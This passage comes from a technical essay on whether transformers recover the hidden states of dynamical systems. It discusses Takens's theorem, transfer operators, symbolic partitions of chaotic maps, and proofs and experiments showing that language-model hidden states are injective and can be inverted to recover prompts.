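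To measure the consequences, Duthé and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole velocity field from the hidden states, then repeated this with a transformer that also received the Reynolds number. The average error was 0.00745 without the number and 0.00011 with it, about 70 times smaller. The first result shows that a model can predict the next reading well even when its hidden states don't distinguish between different flows. The lower error of the second transformer isn't evidence that it recovered the Reynolds number, because the researchers supplied it.

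### Forecasting a system the model has never seen

The studies so far tested each model on the kind of system it had trained on. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin trained a transformer on one system and used it to forecast another. Their model has two layers with one attention head each. It receives up to 512 past readings of one variable, each rounded to one of 100 values. The team repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of systems from a large database.

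The forecasts of unfamiliar systems were more accurate than predicting the mean. The error increased with the statistical difference between the training and test systems, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Since the weights stayed fixed during the test, any information about the new system's dynamics had to come from the readings in the context.

The main evidence for delay embedding comes from experiments by Bao and colleagues on the Lorenz-96 system, in which they varied the number of variables from 3 to 25. They always gave the transformer just one variable, and used the full state to estimate the attractor's dimension separately.

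For each test system, they fitted Markov chains of different orders. A chain of order $k$ predicts the next reading from the last $k$. The order whose predictions were closest to the transformer's increased linearly with the attractor's dimension. They interpret this as the transformer adjusting the number of delays to the system.

They also examined the attention weights. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the attention matrices of the two layers, the *attention rollout* is

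$$R=(I+A_2)(I+A_1),$$

where the identity matrices $I$ stand for the residual connections. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ estimates how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$ through both layers. Bao and colleagues averaged $R$ over many inputs and calculated its stable rank, which here means the sum of its squared entries divided by its largest squared singular value. This also increased linearly with the attractor's dimension.

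### Transfer operators

Their explanation for the forecasts involves a *transfer operator*, the rule that takes a probability distribution over states and moves it one step forward. Suppose that a particle is in the left or right half of a box and changes sides with probability 0.05 at each step. The transfer operator is then

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9. The first belongs to the distribution that never changes, which gives both sides equal probability. The second belongs to the difference between the two sides, which shrinks by 10 percent at each step. Eigenvalues close to 1 indicate regions where the system stays for a long time, such as the two wings of the Lorenz butterfly.

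For a system with continuous states, Ulam's method divides the state space into cells and counts how often the system moves from one cell to another. Bao and colleagues did this with the full states of the test systems. For the transformer, they took each short sequence of readings in the test data, collected the contexts that ended in it, and tabulated the transformer's predictions for the next reading. The largest eigenvalues of the two resulting operators matched closely, and the long-lived regions looked similar, even though the transformer had received only one variable.

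This confirms that the transformer captured the slow behaviour of the test systems. But the operator comes from the transformer's predictions, so any model with equally good predictions would give a similar operator, whatever its hidden states contained. Counting the same short sequences directly in the test data would be a useful comparison.

Their final result concerns the length of the context. If a model estimates the transfer operator by counting, its expected error for a given cell is approximately

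$$\frac{M-1}{2N},$$

where $M$ is the number of cells the system can move to next and $N$ is the number of times the context has visited the cell. The error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If there are three possible successors and the system spends 5 percent of its time in the cell, a context of 512 readings contains about 26 visits and gives an error of 0.039. Half the context gives twice the error. Bao and colleagues found this $1/C$ scaling, where $C$ is the context length, in the transformer's estimate of the long-run distribution.

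When they instead trained separate models with different context lengths, the loss on unfamiliar systems soon stopped improving as the context grew. Their explanation is that the model needs only short sequences of readings. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it uses more delays as the dimension rises, although small improvements may not show up in the loss.

### Does the dimension result follow from Takens's theorem?

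Bao and colleagues describe the linear growth as consistent with Takens's theorem. But the theorem gives a number of readings that is generically sufficient, and doesn't predict how many a trained model will use. The circle and the two masses show that a model could do well with fewer or more readings than that number without contradicting the theorem.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show in *From Kepler to Newton* that a longer context can change what a transformer computes. They trained transformers to predict a planet's position from its earlier positions. Newton's law is a second-order equation, so with small enough time steps, two positions determine the next. With a context of two, linear readers recovered the gravitational force from the hidden states with an $R^2$ of 0.999. With a context of 100, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the readers recovered the shape and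 orientation of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The longer context also gave better predictions.

A planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and its orbit, so both models could be reconstructing the same state. Takens's theorem doesn't predict which of these quantities will be easy to read from a hidden state, or that 100 readings will work better than two.

The two measures that Bao and colleagues use also have problems. A stable rank doesn't count delays. In a single layer with a context of 512, the matrix $I+A$ has a stable rank of about 190 if the head always attends to the previous token, but about 2 if it always attends to the first token, even though the head reads just one earlier token in either case. The measure depends on how the attention pattern changes from position to position, which may have little to do with the number of readings in a delay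 vector.

The Markov order is closer to what the theorem is about, but it can rise for other reasons, such as rounding. If a signal moves by a third of a bin at every step, its current bin doesn't give its exact value. Earlier readings show when it entered the bin, so they help even if there is no hidden variable. All the test systems had 100 bins, but the procedure divides each signal by its average size before rounding, so some signals may use fewer bins than others. Testing the same systems with more bins would show how much rounding matters.

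Changing the number of variables also changes the signal itself. The Lorenz-96 equations are

$$\frac{dx_j}{dt}=F-x_j+x_{j-1}\,(x_{j+1}-x_{j-2}),$$

with the variables arranged in a ring. With three variables, $x_{j+1}$ and $x_{j-2}$ are the same one, so the bracket is zero and every variable settles to the constant $F$. The lowest end of the stated range is therefore a flat line, while larger systems are chaotic. A transformer might use more of its context for an irregular signal without estimating any dimension. One control would be to scramble each signal in a way that preserves its frequencies but destroys its low-dimensional attractor. If the Markov order rose just as much for the scrambled signals, the attractor's dimension would not be the cause.

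### Counting and copying

Bao and colleagues argue that the transformer estimates the transfer operator by counting which readings followed earlier occurrences of the same short sequence. Two-layer transformers are known to be able to do this. Such a sequence is a delay vector, so counting and estimating the transfer operator from delay vectors describe the same computation. The $1/C$ scaling is evidence for counting but not for Takens's theorem in particular, because it would also appear for a random source with no attractor, as long as the source had a suitable finite set of states.

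Copying from the context is a more serious alternative to state recovery as an explanation for accurate forecasts. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes an algorithm with no trained parameters that finds the earlier stretch of the context most similar to the last few readings and repeats what came after it. On 135 chaotic systems, with a context of 512 readings, it forecast more accurately than six pretrained models, including Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. It also reproduced the shapes of the attractors better.

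Its errors also depend on the attractor's dimension. A longer context usually contains a closer match, and the distance to the closest match shrinks roughly in proportion to $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the context length and $d$ is the dimension. On a two-dimensional attractor, four times as much context roughly halves the distance. Across the chaotic systems, the measured exponents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with $1/d$. So a forecaster's performance can depend strongly on a dimension it never estimates. The results did not depend much on how many readings the algorithm compared.

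Bao and colleagues write that their transformer goes beyond this kind of copying, but the only baseline they name is predicting the mean. The scaling laws offer some indirect evidence because the exponents expected from copying and counting differ, but those exponents apply to different kinds of error. A direct test would use contexts in which the same sequence has occurred several times with different continuations. A model that counts should assign each continuation a probability proportional to its frequency, while one that copies the best match should reproduce just one of them.

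Reconstruction theory helps explain why copying works. Different states can produce the same single reading, so comparing several past readings works better than comparing one. Takens's theorem explains why these delay vectors distinguish the states. But the delay vectors are already in the context, and the copying algorithm uses them without building a new representation of the state. Its success is therefore no evidence that a transformer's hidden states contain such a representation.

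*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) proves that if a smooth network predicts a deterministic system accurately enough from the current observation and a context window, then the observation and the window together form an embedding of the system. The same holds if a recurrent network's hidden state replaces the window. The embedding follows from accurate prediction and doesn't depend on any special property of attention.

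State estimation doesn't require attention either. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) proves that a two-layer linear network trained to predict a partly observed linear system learns to approximate a Kalman filter, the standard method of estimating a state from noisy readings. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* reports that transformers can also infer hidden states to predict the outputs of a wide range of systems from examples in their context. Together with the head start of Ostrow's state-space models, these results suggest that training on prediction commonly leads models to recover a state, and that attention allows this but doesn't explain it.

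### Larger models

Larger pretrained models often copy as well. Zhang and Gilpin show Chronos, a 200-million-parameter transformer, forecasting a Lorenz variable by finding a similar earlier stretch and repeating what followed it. But Chronos was more accurate than an algorithm that only copies when the context was short, so it must also use other methods, such as continuing a local trend.

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, started from DynaMix, a recurrent model pretrained on dynamical systems, and simplified it step by step. They ended with a rule that has only two parameters, or one if the data contain no noise. In the second case it is

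$$z_{t+1}=c_{\tau+1}+\alpha\,(z_t-c_\tau),$$

where $z_t$ is the current state, $c_\tau$ is the most similar state in the context, and $c_{\tau+1}$ is the one that followed it. With $\alpha=0$ and delay vectors as states, this is the copying algorithm. Other values of $\alpha$ keep part of the difference between the current state and its match, so the forecast can leave the recorded path and even become chaotic.

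This rule rivalled much larger models at reproducing the long-term behaviour of systems it had not been trained on, so again, good forecasts and a realistic attractor don't require a rich internal state. Hemmer and colleagues also found that fitting the rule to predict one step ahead often led back to plain copying, whereas fitting it to long-term behaviour did not. Most of the transformers in this section were trained on one-step prediction, so they too could plausibly have learned to copy.

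Even if a hidden state contains the right information, the model may not use it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The paper then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, but its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The transformer showed little tendency to generalise from the Newtonian state.

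In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in nine pretrained forecasting models, including Chronos-2, TimesFM 3 and Moirai. They generated signals with known properties, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. These properties stay constant within a signal, so they are parameters of the source rather than its changing state, but we can still ask whether the model uses them.

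The first test measured how well a linear reader could recover each property from the hidden states. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the reader achieved more than 95 percent of the score of a reference estimate that had extra information about the source. The second test changed one property of the input, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the forecast changed as it should. The median response was only 0.46, on a scale where 1 is the response of a reference forecaster that knows the source's law. Three models responded to a change in slope in the wrong direction.

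Yang and colleagues could produce the correct response with little error by editing the hidden states directly, so the models were capable of it. But changing the input usually moved the hidden states in a different direction from these edits. Recovering a property from a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the forecast depends on that property correctly. The same limitation applies to the decoding scores of Ostrow and colleagues.

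## What happens to the theorems when observations are discrete tokens?

In the experiments on physical signals, transformers received real numbers, or numbers rounded to one of 100 values. A language model receives tokens, each chosen from a list. The reconstruction theorems require every observation to be a real number that depends smoothly on the state, and tokens fail this condition however we number them.

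### Where the proof stops

*Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) extends the result of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli to observation functions that are continuous but not smooth, so lack of smoothness alone would be a minor problem. But suppose the states form a connected set, such as a circle, and the observation function gives each state one of finitely many symbols. If the function is continuous, it must give every state the same symbol, because it can't change from one symbol to another without jumping. A function that gives different symbols to different states in the set is therefore discontinuous.

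Some fractal attractors have gaps where a symbol can change without a jump, but a counting argument covers these too. With $V$ symbols, $n$ readings can form at most $V^n$ different lists, so if there are infinitely many states, at least one list is shared by infinitely many of them. Llemma-7B's vocabulary of 32,016 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ lists of ten tokens, but even a single circle has infinitely many states. Longer lists can shrink the groups of states that share a list, but no finite length separates every state.

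The dimension count behind Takens's theorem also fails for discrete tokens. Requiring two states to give the same real-valued reading typically lowers the dimension of the set of matching pairs by one. Requiring the same symbol doesn't lower it, because two states well inside that symbol's region can both move a little in any direction and still match. A small change to the measurement function only shifts the edges of this full-dimensional set of pairs.

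### The doubling map

The doubling map is a simple chaotic system that shows what we can still learn from symbols. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point.

Suppose an observer writes 0 when $x$ is in the lower half of the interval and 1 when it is in the upper half. If $x$ starts at 0.3, the first ten symbols are 0100110011, which are also the first ten binary digits of 0.3 after the point. Each symbol halves the range of possible starting points, so $n$ symbols narrow it to an interval of width $2^{-n}$. After ten symbols, the starting point must lie between about 0.2998 and 0.3008.

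A second observer records only whether $x$ lies between 1/4 and 3/4. This also gives two symbols that each cover half of the interval, but they can never separate $x$ from $1-x$. From 0.3 the point visits 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and from 0.7 it visits 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The two positions add up to 1 at every step, and the middle region is symmetric about 1/2, so the two starting points always produce the same symbols.

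Nobody can tell from the symbols alone which instrument is the good one. If the starting point is uniformly random, both instruments produce each of the 1,024 possible lists of ten symbols with equal probability, so both records look like tosses of a fair coin.

Even the good record locates the point precisely only at the start. Its ten symbols narrow the starting position to within 0.001, but by the tenth reading the map has doubled that uncertainty nine times, to one half, so the record determines only which half the point is in now. Readings that determined the first state exactly would avoid this problem, but symbols leave some uncertainty, which the map magnifies. This matters for language models because they must predict the next token from only the tokens so far. For the doubling map, no record of past halves improves on a fifty-fifty guess about the next one.

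### Generating partitions

A *partition* divides the states into regions and gives each region a symbol. It is *generating* if the infinite sequence of symbols identifies the state, with exceptions usually allowed on a set of probability zero. For the doubling map, the partition into two halves is generating, but the partition into middle and outer regions is not.

For an invertible system, the infinite symbol sequence extends into both the past and the future. Kennel and Buhl (2002), in *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*, represent it as a point in a square, with one coordinate computed from the present and past symbols and the other from the future symbols. A model that reads from left to right has no access to the future symbols that determine the second coordinate.

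The exceptional points for the doubling map are those that reach 1/2, where the symbol changes from 0 to 1. The record from 1/2 is 1000…, while records from numbers just below it begin 0111…, so the records of neighbouring points can differ from the first symbol onwards. Records also jump at every other fraction between 0 and 1 whose denominator is a power of two. A randomly chosen number has zero probability of being one of these fractions.

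*The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) defines a generating partition more strictly, as one that gives a topological conjugacy, a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. No such correspondence can exist on a connected set of states, because the set of symbol sequences has gaps everywhere. Krieger's topological theorem, which *Symbolic extensions and uniform generators for topological regular flows* (2018) quotes, concerns this same correspondence. One condition is that the system is expansive, meaning that any two different states are at some time further apart than a fixed distance.

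Symbols can locate the state of a circle rotation even though the rotation isn't expansive. Burguet and Downarowicz (2017), in *Uniform generators, symbolic extensions with an embedding, and structure of periodic orbits*, note that any division of the circle into two arcs is enough if the step is an irrational fraction of a full turn. With two half-circles, $n$ symbols then divide the circle into $2n$ arcs with an average width of $180/n$ degrees. Ten symbols leave an average arc of 18 degrees, and a thousand leave 0.18. With a step of 30 degrees, the record repeats after twelve ticks and never narrows the angle to less than a 30-degree arc, whereas two exact cosines gave the angle completely.

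### How rare are good partitions?

A generating partition often exists. According to *Complementability and maximality in different contexts* (2018), Krieger proved that an invertible ergodic system with finite entropy $h$ has one with at most $\lfloor 2^h\rfloor+1$ regions. The entropy $h$ is the largest average amount of new information, in bits per tick, that any finite partition can extract from the system. A system with an entropy of 1 bit therefore needs at most three symbols.

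But the observer of a text can't choose the partition, since the vocabulary comes with the data. Takens's theorem holds for almost every observation function, and any function for which it fails has others arbitrarily close for which it holds. Partitions have no comparable guarantee. Suppose the observer of the doubling map records only whether $x$ is below 0.01. Each symbol carries at most 0.08 bits on average, whereas by the Kolmogorov–Sinai theorem a generating partition must capture the map's full entropy of 1 bit per step. Moving the threshold slightly, say to 0.011, barely changes the information per symbol, so no nearby partition is generating either.

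*Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series* (Bollt, Stanford and colleagues, 2000) examines the consequences of a misplaced threshold. Its main example is the tent map, $x\mapsto 1-2|x-\tfrac12|$, for which a threshold at 1/2 gives a generating partition. If the threshold is at 0.6, 0.45 and 0.55 receive the same symbol and both map to 0.9, so no later symbol can distinguish them. The same is true of every mirror-image pair between 0.4 and 0.6. Any threshold between 0 and 1 other than 1/2 causes a similar loss.

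Bollt and colleagues also computed the topological entropy, which measures how quickly the number of different symbol lists grows with their length. As the threshold moves away from 1/2, the entropy falls and rises irregularly because lists that disappear can return. For example, the list *abbba*, where *a* means below the threshold, occurs with a threshold of 0.375, is impossible at 0.3125, and occurs again at 0.25. The tent map merges states, so Takens's theorem wouldn't cover it in any case, but they found similar behaviour in the Hénon map, which is invertible, and in measurements of a chemical reaction.

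Kennel and Buhl conclude that, in contrast to delay embedding, "simple partitions are not generically satisfactory". They know of no general theory for finding a generating partition beyond one dimension. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) adds that nobody knows or can compute a generating partition even for most standard textbook systems.

### The closest results to a Takens theorem for symbols

The counting argument shows that a fixed number of symbols from a fixed alphabet cannot embed infinitely many states. The closest results use only the rank order of the readings and let the number of readings go to infinity. For example, the readings 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 have the *ordinal pattern* "second, first, third" when ranked from largest to smallest.

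*On the Relation of KS Entropy and Permutation Entropy* (Keller, Unakafov and Unakafova, 2014) gives two theorems of this type. One holds for generic pairs of a smooth invertible rule and a smooth observation on a compact manifold. The other covers fractal sets, under conditions on dimension and short cycles like those in the theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli. In both cases, the entropy computed from the ordinal patterns approaches the system's true entropy as the patterns get longer. This limit gives a property of the whole system, but not its state at a given moment.

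A theorem in *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy via separation properties of order-generated sigma-algebras* (Antoniouk, Keller and Maksymenko, 2013) comes closer to recovering the state. In an ergodic system, ever-longer ordinal patterns, which record only the rank order of readings, keep all the information in the real-valued readings, except on a set of probability zero. Ranks are enough because a reading that exceeds 700 of the next 1,000 probably lies near the 70th percentile of all readings, and further comparisons narrow its position.

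Both results depend on real-valued readings that the observer can compare no matter how small the difference. They also need an alphabet of order patterns that grows with the number of readings, from 6 for three readings to about 3.6 million for ten. If the readings are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, ranking them by token number reveals at most which token each one was.

*Numerical Estimation of Invariance Entropy for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) reports that a system's entropy sets the smallest data rate above which a receiver can estimate the system's state over a digital channel with arbitrarily small error. For the doubling map, any rate above one bit per tick is enough. But in this control-theory setting, a sender who knows the state can choose what to transmit. The observer who records halves receives one bit per tick from a fixed code and still knows little about the current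 state.

### Do token vectors restore continuity?

The observations remain discrete even though a transformer converts each token to a vector in a continuous space and every later step is smooth. The conversion only replaces a list of $V$ symbols with a list of $V$ vectors. The map from the source's state to the vector still passes through the choice of a token, so it takes at most $V$ values and jumps between them.

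The theorem applies if we treat the texts themselves as the states. With a finite vocabulary and a limit on length, there are finitely many texts, and every function on a finite set of separate points is continuous. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* notes that the box-counting version of the embedding theorem holds for any compact set, which includes a finite one. A set of $N$ points never needs more than $N$ boxes to cover it, however small the boxes are, so its dimension $d$ is zero, the bound $2d+1$ equals 1, and a single reading is generically enough for an embedding.

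This is true, but it only means that if we assign randomly chosen real numbers to finitely many texts, no two texts will get the same number. It implies nothing about the source that produced the texts. The single reading is also of no practical use. If it ranges from 0 to 1, then among the $10^{45}$ possible texts of ten tokens, at least two must have readings within about $10^{-45}$ of each other, far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also considers only finitely many prompts when proving that hidden states generically distinguish them.

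A stronger version of the reply treats the token vectors as samples from a continuous surface. The Takens-style theorem of Robinson and colleagues concerns a smooth manifold that contains all the token vectors, and the model's layers are defined at every point on it. For Llemma-7B, they take the manifold's dimension to be at most 28, so the theorem requires more than 56 measurements. Three probabilities at each of 30 response positions give 90 measurements.

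The theorem has content for such a manifold, but the tokens alone don't determine which manifold to use. Any finite set of points also lies on a smooth curve, which would reduce the requirement to three measurements. The figure of 28 comes from an estimate of how the number of nearby tokens grows with distance. On a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, this number should grow roughly like $r^d$, where $r$ is the distance. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this in GPT2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Around many tokens, the growth rate changed in ways that a manifold without sharp bends doesn't allow, so the containing manifold must be larger than the set the tokens seem to sample.

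The theorem also assumes that the model's output vector is fed back smoothly into the input window. The generation loop doesn't satisfy this assumption because it picks a token at each step. One procedure that Robinson and colleagues tried avoids this problem by recording all 32,016 probabilities for the first response token only.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) shows that models respond sensibly to inputs between tokens. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues gave each token a duration $d_k$, which multiplies its attention weight before normalisation. In the ordinary model, $d_k=1$ for every token. When they asked Llama3-8B to count four repetitions of "apple" and gradually shortened those tokens, its most probable answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 similar tasks, they saw on average 190 percent more distinct answers than the one expected if the model treated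 words as indivisible. The models also assigned meanings to vectors partway between two token vectors.

These results help an analyst who can feed arbitrary vectors to a model and wants to study it as a continuous system. They don't help the model reconstruct the source of its text, because that source produces only discrete tokens.

### Finely binned signals

The best case for applying the theorems to symbols is a physical signal that an instrument rounds into narrow bins. Suppose the bins have width $\delta$ and two states $x$ and $y$ produce the same list of $M$ binned readings. Their exact readings then differ by at most $\delta$ each. If the delay map is a stable embedding with lower constant $\epsilon_l$, in the sense of Eftekhari and colleagues, it follows that

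$$\lVert x-y\rVert\le\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\epsilon_l}}.$$

The binned readings therefore locate the state to within a fixed multiple of the bin width.

On the circle, dividing the range of cosines from −1 to 1 into 100 equal bins makes each bin 0.02 wide. With a step of 30 degrees, two binned readings can be the same only for angles within about 4.4 degrees of each other. Twelve readings reduce this to 1.6 degrees. With a step of 179 degrees, where small errors matter far more, two binned readings are the same for 27 and −27 degrees.

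Fine binning behaves like a small measurement error, so an argument based on delay embedding can hold approximately. In a chaotic system, the approximation is useful only for short-term prediction because small errors grow quickly. In the doubling map, for example, an uncertainty of 0.01 doubles at each step and fills the whole interval within seven steps. Within these limits, the argument is reasonable for the binned signals in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*.

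Narrow bins alone are not enough, though. Kennel and Buhl describe a partition that cuts the state space into arbitrarily small boxes and gives each box a random symbol from a small alphabet. In a record of limited length, almost every reading falls in a new box, so the symbols look like pure noise even though the system is deterministic. The bound above works because bins have an order, and states with similar readings fall in the same bin or neighbouring ones. A transformer that stores a separate vector for each bin has to learn this order from the data.

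### Why words are different

Words have no comparable order. A token's number in the vocabulary is arbitrary, and alphabetical order puts "cat" nearer to "catalogue" than to "kitten". Approximate reconstruction requires similar states of the source to produce similar words. Learned token vectors don't guarantee this, although they place many related words close together. A slight change in a speaker's confidence can turn "yes" into "no", while "hot" and "cold" describe very different weather but can have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences.

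Text also has no equivalent of narrowing the bins. Halving the width of a thermometer's bins gives a more precise temperature, and repeated halving approaches the exact reading. A larger vocabulary might store "unhappy" as one token instead of "un" and "happy", but the text stays the same and is not measured any more finely. For ordinary words, we have no underlying real-valued reading that better vocabularies would approach.

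Some texts contain binned signals written in digits, such as a weather log that gives temperatures to one decimal place. A second decimal place would make the bins ten times narrower. The bound for binned signals could apply to such numbers if the other conditions held.

Words may still happen to form a good partition of the states of some source of ordinary prose. Kennel and Buhl developed a test for this in physical systems. They look for moments with similar symbol sequences and check whether the states at those moments were also close. Using 2,000 points from the chaotic Ikeda map, they searched for the partition with the fewest mismatches and found one close to the partition computed from the map's equations. But the test needs a record of the states alongside the symbols, and no such record exists for the source of ordinary prose.

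## Do hidden states and text determine each other?

Finitely many tokens can't determine the exact state of a source whose states vary continuously, but anyone with the text and the model's weights can compute every hidden state by running the network. It is less obvious whether a hidden state determines the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last token's vector has 4,096 entries whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand, and attention computes averages, which can be equal for different inputs. An analyst may have a hidden state and want to recover the text that produced it, or may see only the model's output and want to recover its internal state.

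### Different prompts give different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. They consider a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length $K$. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's hidden state after the last layer, for a prompt $s$ and weights $\theta$. Draw the initial weights at random from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train the network for a finite number $T$ of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then with probability 1,

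$$s\neq s'\;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T)\neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts of up to $K$ tokens.

The proof fixes two prompts and asks for which weights they collide, that is, for which weights the function

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

is zero. This function is *real-analytic*, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Exponentials, sums, products, compositions, and quotients with nonzero denominators all preserve this property, and a transformer with a smooth activation function such as GELU needs little else. A real-analytic function that is zero on a region of positive volume is zero everywhere. So either the two prompts collide for all weights, or the colliding weights have volume zero, like a curve in a plane. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic. It is zero on half the number line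 and positive on the other half, so a proof of this kind doesn't apply to it.

To rule out the first possibility, that $h$ is zero everywhere, the proof needs only one set of weights that gives the two prompts different last hidden states. The resulting network doesn't have to resemble a trained model. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set all the weights inside the layers to zero. The last hidden state is then the sum of a token vector and a position vector, which they choose so that the sums differ between the prompts. If the prompts differ only at an earlier token, as "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" do, the researchers make one attention head at the last position put nearly all its attention on the second word and copy a value that differs between "cat" and "dog". The set of weights that makes a given pair collide therefore has volume zero.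 There are finitely many pairs, so these sets together also have volume zero, and randomly drawn weights avoid every collision with probability 1.

Training could in principle undo this by moving many different networks to the same collision. Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$, the loss is $\theta^2/2$, and two prompts collide at $\theta=0$. One gradient step of size 1 sends every $\theta$ to exactly 0, so every network would have the collision. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9, so only a network that started at 0 is ever at exactly 0.

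A gradient descent step $\theta\mapsto\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$ can flatten a region onto a set of volume zero only where the determinant of $I-\eta\nabla^2L(\theta)$ is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues calculate that this determinant is positive when all the weights are zero and $\eta$ is below 1. Because the determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of volume zero. The set of weights that a step sends into a collision therefore has volume zero, and the same argument applies to each further step, even if every step uses a different batch of training data.

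The example with one weight also shows that the theorem can hold even when training brings states very close to a collision. After 100 steps of size 0.1, $\theta$ is about 38,000 times closer to zero, where the collision occurs, than it was at the start, but it isn't exactly zero. If two prompts have the same continuations in the training data, training may well push their states together in this way.

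Takens's theorem gives no reason to think that training avoids its exceptions. Nikolaou and colleagues do give a reason to think that training avoids exact collisions, at least for an idealised form of training. Von Strauss extends their argument to every layer and to other smooth training methods, including Adam, but the extended argument does not cover common practices such as clipping gradients or weights and training in low precision.

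### How this differs from Takens's theorem

Both results establish that a map is injective, with negligible exceptions. The exceptions are certain choices of system and observation function in Takens's theorem, and certain weights of the network that receives the observations in Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. The theorem about transformers therefore provides no way to distinguish two states of a source that produce the same text.

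The theorem also doesn't describe reconstruction in Takens's sense. A delay map recovers information missing from each single reading, whereas a transformer receives the whole prompt, and the theorem establishes only that the last hidden state retains it. The proof uses neither delays nor a rule that moves states forward in time.

Dimension doesn't matter here either, as with any finite set of texts. The networks that separate two prompts in the proof can do so in a single entry of the hidden state. So for almost all weights, that entry alone identifies the entire prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights.

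Every map on a finite set is continuous, so the map from texts to hidden states doesn't have to keep similar inputs close together, as an embedding of an attractor does. Two paraphrases may have distant hidden states, and two unrelated texts may have states that differ only in the twentieth decimal place. Whether this happens in practice has to be measured.

### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code. They compared the prompts' last-token states in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and Phi, and found no pair closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last layer. This distance grows partly because the vectors get longer. In a separate study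 of Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss divided the separation by the average vector length and found that the result stayed roughly stable from layer to layer.

Randomly sampled prompts are an easy test because most of them have little in common. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also took the ten prompts with the closest last-token states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They again report no collisions, across more than 343 billion pairs per model.

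Gemma's vocabulary yields just over 34 billion pairs of tokens, so the total of 343 billion corresponds to comparing continuations of the same prompt, for each of the ten prompts. These continuations differ only in their final token, which is the easiest difference to detect in the last hidden state. A difference near the beginning of a long text would be a harder test.

On real hardware, hidden states have finite precision, so some long prompts must produce the same last hidden state. If each entry of that state in Llama 3.1 8B is a 16-bit number, the whole vector has 65,536 bits. Choosing a token from the vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so from roughly 3,900 tokens onwards there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens.

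This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes numbers of unlimited precision. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to any stored network, because the weights a computer can represent form a finite set, which has volume zero. Almost all the prompts in this count are random strings of tokens, so the count doesn't imply that meaningful texts collide. The searches suggest that such collisions are at least very rare.

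### Recovering the text

If different prompts have different hidden states, a prompt can in principle be recovered from its hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt using the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until the computed state matches the given one. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position.

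For a vocabulary $\mathcal V$ and a prompt of $T$ tokens, this takes at most $T|\mathcal V|$ trials. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 20 tokens, that is about a million trials, while there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. The algorithm uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It exactly recovered all of 100 such prompts, including ten made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying the tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt.

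In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the published SIPIT code on another 100 ten-token prompts, and it again recovered all of them. They also developed a method that adjusts a continuous vector until the network's hidden state matches the target, then looks for a token whose vector is close by. With at most 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, this method recovered 66.9 percent of the prompts. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, it recovered 97.5 percent.

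Most of the failures involved common function words, whose token vectors have many close neighbours. The correct token was usually among the nearest candidates, but the search had settled slightly closer to another one. So even when exactly one prompt fits a set of hidden states, a reasonable method may not find it.

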